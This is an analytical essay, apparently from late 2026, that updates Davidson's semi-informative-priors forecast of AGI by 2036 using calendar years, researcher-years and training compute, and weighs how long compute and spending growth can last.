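According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment instead of revenue, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as on what the systems can already do.

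## What do the three units imply at the end of 2026?

Seventy calendar years have passed since 1956, but a forecaster can count them all as failures only if nobody has built AGI. One way to check is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, succeeds on 41.3% of the projects, according to the company's page about the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeds on 20.8%. AGI as Davidson defines it would have to do almost any mental work as well as a person and for no more money, so a system that fails on most freelance projects does not qualify.

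This may soon change. The best score was 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for an earlier Fable model. People who define AGI more loosely may soon stop counting. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as matching most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but finds that it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

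### The 2021 assumptions against events

Davidson had to guess how fast each input would grow between 2020 and 2036. Some of his guesses have aged much better than others.

| Input | Davidson's assumption for 2020 to 2036 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI researchers | Grows 11% a year | Has probably grown 10% to 20% a year since 2012 |
| Price of compute | Falls by 2 orders of magnitude | Fell by about 1.2 by mid-2025 |
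| Cost of the largest training run | $100 million or $100 billion | $490 million in 2025 |
| Compute in the largest training run | Rises by 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude | Rose by 3.2 by mid-2025 |

His cautious scenario allowed sixteen years for an increase in compute that took five, mainly because developers spent more than he expected. Grok 4 cost almost five times as much as the run he imagined for 2036, though only about half of the $1 billion he assumed for 2036 when he extended his forecasts to 2100. He also expected the price of compute to fall about half as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as it has since GPT-3.

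The $100 billion scenario no longer looks extreme. On a logarithmic scale, Grok 4's cost was already almost halfway from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $100 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run would cost $100 billion by late 2029, or by early 2031 if nobody has spent more than xAI did on Grok 4 and the trend only resumes now. Such a run would still be a huge expense for one company, at twice the $50 billion that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend on all its compute in 2026.

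Someone at the end of 2020 who knew how far compute would rise by 2026 could have put the chance of AGI by then at 3.2/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.2), or 6.6%. In Davidson's cautious scenario, the chance was 7% for the whole period to 2036. Developers have therefore already used nearly all the compute that forecast was based on without building AGI.

### The forecasts from today

The formula needs only new values for the failures so far and the trials to come. For calendar years, 70 trials have failed and 10 remain before the end of 2036. At 11% growth, those periods count as 173.5 and 24.8 typical years of research. Compute has risen 20.9 orders of magnitude since 1956 without producing AGI, and if it grows fivefold a year until 2036 it will rise another 7.0. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chances of AGI by the end of 2036 are

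calendar years: 10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 2.6%

researcher-years: 24.8 / (299 + 173.5 + 24.8) = 5.0%

compute: 7.0 / (27.3 + 20.9 + 7.0) = 12.7%.

The forecasts for calendar years and researcher-years are exactly five-eighths of what they were at the end of 2020. The numerator has shrunk from sixteen years to ten, while the denominators are unchanged because six years have moved from the future to the past. The compute forecast from the same method was 7% or 12% in 2021 and has risen since, although less time remains.

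Fivefold growth until 2036 is hard to believe, though. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach about $135 trillion in 2036, which is more than the world now produces in a year. Growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy. The table shows the effect of different slowdowns.

| Growth of the largest training run | Orders of magnitude by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
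|---|---|---|
| 5× a year throughout | 7.0 | 12.7% |
| 5× until 2030, then 2.5×, the current growth in sales of AI computing power | 5.2 | 9.7% |
| 5× until 2027, then 2.9×, if training runs stop getting longer | 4.9 | 9.2% |
| 5× until 2030, then 1.5×, from cheaper chips alone | 3.8 | 7.3% |

The third row is based on Epoch AI's warning that compute growth could slow after 2027, because longer runs have provided about a third of the growth so far. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once. In the last row, companies stop raising the budget for their largest run after 2030, so its compute grows only as fast as chips improve, by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

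These figures assume that Grok 4 still holds the record. A secret run ten times as large would only lower the 12.7% to 12.5%, because it would move one order of magnitude into the past. The growth rate matters much more. If nobody has beaten Grok 4, the record has grown about 3.1-fold a year since GPT-3, and continuing at that pace would also give 9.2%.

The researcher-year forecast depends on the estimate of recent hiring. If the workforce grew by 11% a year until 2012, has grown by 15% a year since and continues at that rate, the chance rises from 5.0% to 6.3%. With 20% growth instead of 15%, the chance is 8.0%, which is higher than the compute forecast in the harshest slowdown.

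### How much still depends on the starting point

A forecaster's first-trial probability remains a matter of judgement, and six more years of failure have not settled it.

| Unit | First-trial probability 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.9% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 2.1% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Compute, growth from chips alone after 2030 | 3.3% | 7.3% | 11% |
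| Compute, 5× a year throughout | 5.9% | 12.7% | 19% |

The choice of unit changes the forecast by a factor of up to six for people who start from 1/1000, and by a factor of about three for those who start from 1/100. The gap has grown since 2021, when even a sceptic's forecasts were all between 1.5% and 2%. Davidson's low estimate for compute combined a $100 million run with an exchange rate, X, of 10, and developers now spend far more than $100 million on a run.

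A high X still lowers the compute forecast considerably. When X is 10.5, which follows from threefold algorithmic progress and 11% growth in research, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.2% with steady growth in compute. With the harshest slowdown it is 4.7%, slightly lower than the forecast for researcher-years.

The exchange rate was only one of Davidson's four methods for compute, and the others have moved further.

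| Method | Harshest slowdown | 5× a year throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 7.3% | 12.7% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% | 21% |
| Log-uniform prior | 20% | 36% |
| Average | 12% | 21% |

In 2021 the four methods gave averages of 11% for the cheaper run and 20% for the more expensive one over sixteen years. They now give about the same averages over ten years, mostly because of faster growth in compute. Developers have also passed 5.7 of the log-uniform prior's 20 orders of magnitude without building AGI, which raises the chance for each remaining order of magnitude from 4% to 5.2%.

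Davidson's combined forecast put about a third of the weight on calendar years, about a quarter each on researcher-years and compute, and the rest on the possibility that AGI cannot be built. With similar weights, the new numbers give a roughly 5% to 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, depending on future compute. His central estimate in 2021 was about 8%.

### Why a slowdown concentrates the probability

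The chance of AGI in any one year is that year's new trials divided by all the virtual and real trials up to the end of that year. For compute, this total is about 49 orders of magnitude in 2027 and would be 52 in 2036 after the harshest slowdown. Because the total changes so little, the yearly chance is almost proportional to the orders of magnitude of compute added that year. It is 0.7/49, or 1.4%, while compute grows fivefold a year, and 0.17/52, or 0.3%, if growth comes only from cheaper chips.

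The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 5.5% in both cases, because they don't differ until then. That is less than half of the 12.7% chance for the decade with steady growth, and three-quarters of the 7.3% chance with the slowdown. If growth slows and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, it would take 17 more years, until about 2048, to accumulate another 5.5% chance.

A slowdown lowers the probability of AGI from 2030 onwards without raising it before then. Even if most of the chance falls within the next four years, the probability of AGI in those years is still small on this prior.

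The unit also affects how concentrated the probability of AGI is. The table gives the chance of AGI in a single year, assuming that it has not arrived earlier and that growth in the relevant input slows after 2030.

| Unit | Slowdown after 2030 | Chance in 2027 | Chance in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | None possible | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| Researcher-years | The workforce stops growing | 0.52% | 0.32% |
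| Compute | Only chips improve | 1.4% | 0.33% |

Calendar years arrive at the same rate whatever companies spend, so counting them produces no concentration. Counting researcher-years produces mild concentration. Even if nobody added researchers after 2030, those already employed would keep adding to the total, and the forecast for 2036 would fall only from 5.0% to 4.3%. A record for the largest run is different, because another run of the same size would not raise it.

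By 2036 the three units give almost the same yearly chance of AGI. They give different chances today because AI's inputs are growing unusually fast, and most of the difference would disappear once that growth ended.

### How long can the growth last?

Some forecasters argue that either AGI will arrive by about 2030 or progress will slow sharply. Each generation of models costs several times as much as the last, so within a few years a single training run would cost as much as the richest technology companies earn in profit. Chip factories and power stations would have to expand at the same pace. Better algorithms could make up for some of the slower growth in compute, but improving them steadily takes a research workforce that keeps doubling and more compute for experiments. Companies therefore have a few years to build systems that either earn enough to pay for the next step or do much of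 the research themselves.

When training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute rises a thousandfold in about two and a half years. If each grew by only 50% a year, the same rise would take eight and a half years.

The workforce is the less urgent of the two limits. The leading companies cannot keep doubling their staff every year, but the field could grow at Davidson's assumed rate of 11% a year for another decade. Stanford HAI counted about 523,000 people doing visible AI work in the countries it covered in 2025, and that rate would raise the number to about 1.6 million by 2036, which does not seem impossible.

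Growth in compute is harder to sustain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) examines how long the leading companies can grow faster than the world's supply of chips. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. They can still grow by taking a larger share. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which gave it more compute without adding to the world's stock of chips.

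The two companies' compute can outgrow the world's for only a few more years. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. More recent figures suggest a faster rise. Judging by its spending, OpenAI's compute is growing about 4.5-fold a year, and Anthropic's is growing faster, while Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the companies' compute grew 4.5-fold a year and the world's 2.6-fold, their share would go from a fifth to 80% in two and a half years instead of five.

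After that, the leading companies can increase their compute only as fast as the industry builds data centres. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, that spending would have to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

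The analysis gives a good reason to expect slower growth in total compute around 2030, although its estimates of each company's share are tentative. It is weaker evidence about when Davidson's measure would slow. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take less than 2% of what OpenAI's chips could do in a year, so a company could raise the record tenfold by giving one run a larger share of its compute. To raise it by 2.8 orders of magnitude, as the forecasts above assume for 2030, a developer would need about 155 billion H100-hours. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could supply that in a year, and the stock should be many times larger by 2030.

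Companies may not want to train such a model. According to Transformer, Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. The record could therefore stop rising long before chips run short, as it seems to have done since July 2025.

Epoch AI also doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029. With a constant budget, companies would keep adding chips for several years, and each new generation would be better than the last. They could also train new models with the compute they already own. The largest slowdown in the forecasts above is therefore probably too severe, and roughly the 9% to 10% in the middle rows is more reasonable.

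The limit on money could also rise. Anthropic's annual revenue rate went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, though Epoch AI considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable. If AI systems earned enough to pay for another decade of fivefold growth, or did so much research that the size of the human workforce stopped mattering, they would probably be close to AGI already. The "AGI by 2030 or slower progress" argument allows for this, but it puts too much weight on 2030, because shortages of money, power, chips and researchers are unlikely to begin in the same year.

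### What the prior leaves out

These numbers describe what the person in isolation should believe, so they don't account for anything AI systems can do. For example, the rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months doesn't change them.

Forecasters who look at the systems expect much faster progress. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect automated researchers to overtake the best human ones in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is narrower than AGI but involves some of the hardest mental work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a smaller test, in which their colleague Anson Ho gave AI systems tasks from his own research job. The systems failed all of them, but he forecast that they would succeed by the end of the decade. On a broader set of Epoch AI's tasks in October 2026, the best models scored 65%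 on average.

A forecaster can combine such evidence with the prior by estimating how many times more likely the evidence would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 than if it were not. The table shows the resulting probability for a ratio of 20, chosen only for illustration, and the ratio needed for an even chance.

| Unit | Prior chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | After evidence 20 times as likely | Ratio needed for 50% |
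|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.1% | 18% | 92 |
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 2.1% | 30% | 48 |
| Compute, 5× a year | 5.5% | 54% | 17 |

The choice of unit still matters a lot to someone with strong evidence. Two people who agree completely about what Fable 5.2 can do might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 18% and 54%, because the first started by counting calendar years and the second by counting compute.

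In 2021, Davidson thought that the evidence from AI systems should lower his prior for the next few years. The evidence now seems to favor raising it, but nobody has a good method for measuring how strongly. Hong and colleagues point out that test scores have often risen quickly and then turned out to be a poor guide to performance in ordinary jobs. The ratio therefore depends mostly on how much human work resembles tasks with answers a computer can check, and the failures on Epoch AI's own work suggest that much of it does not.
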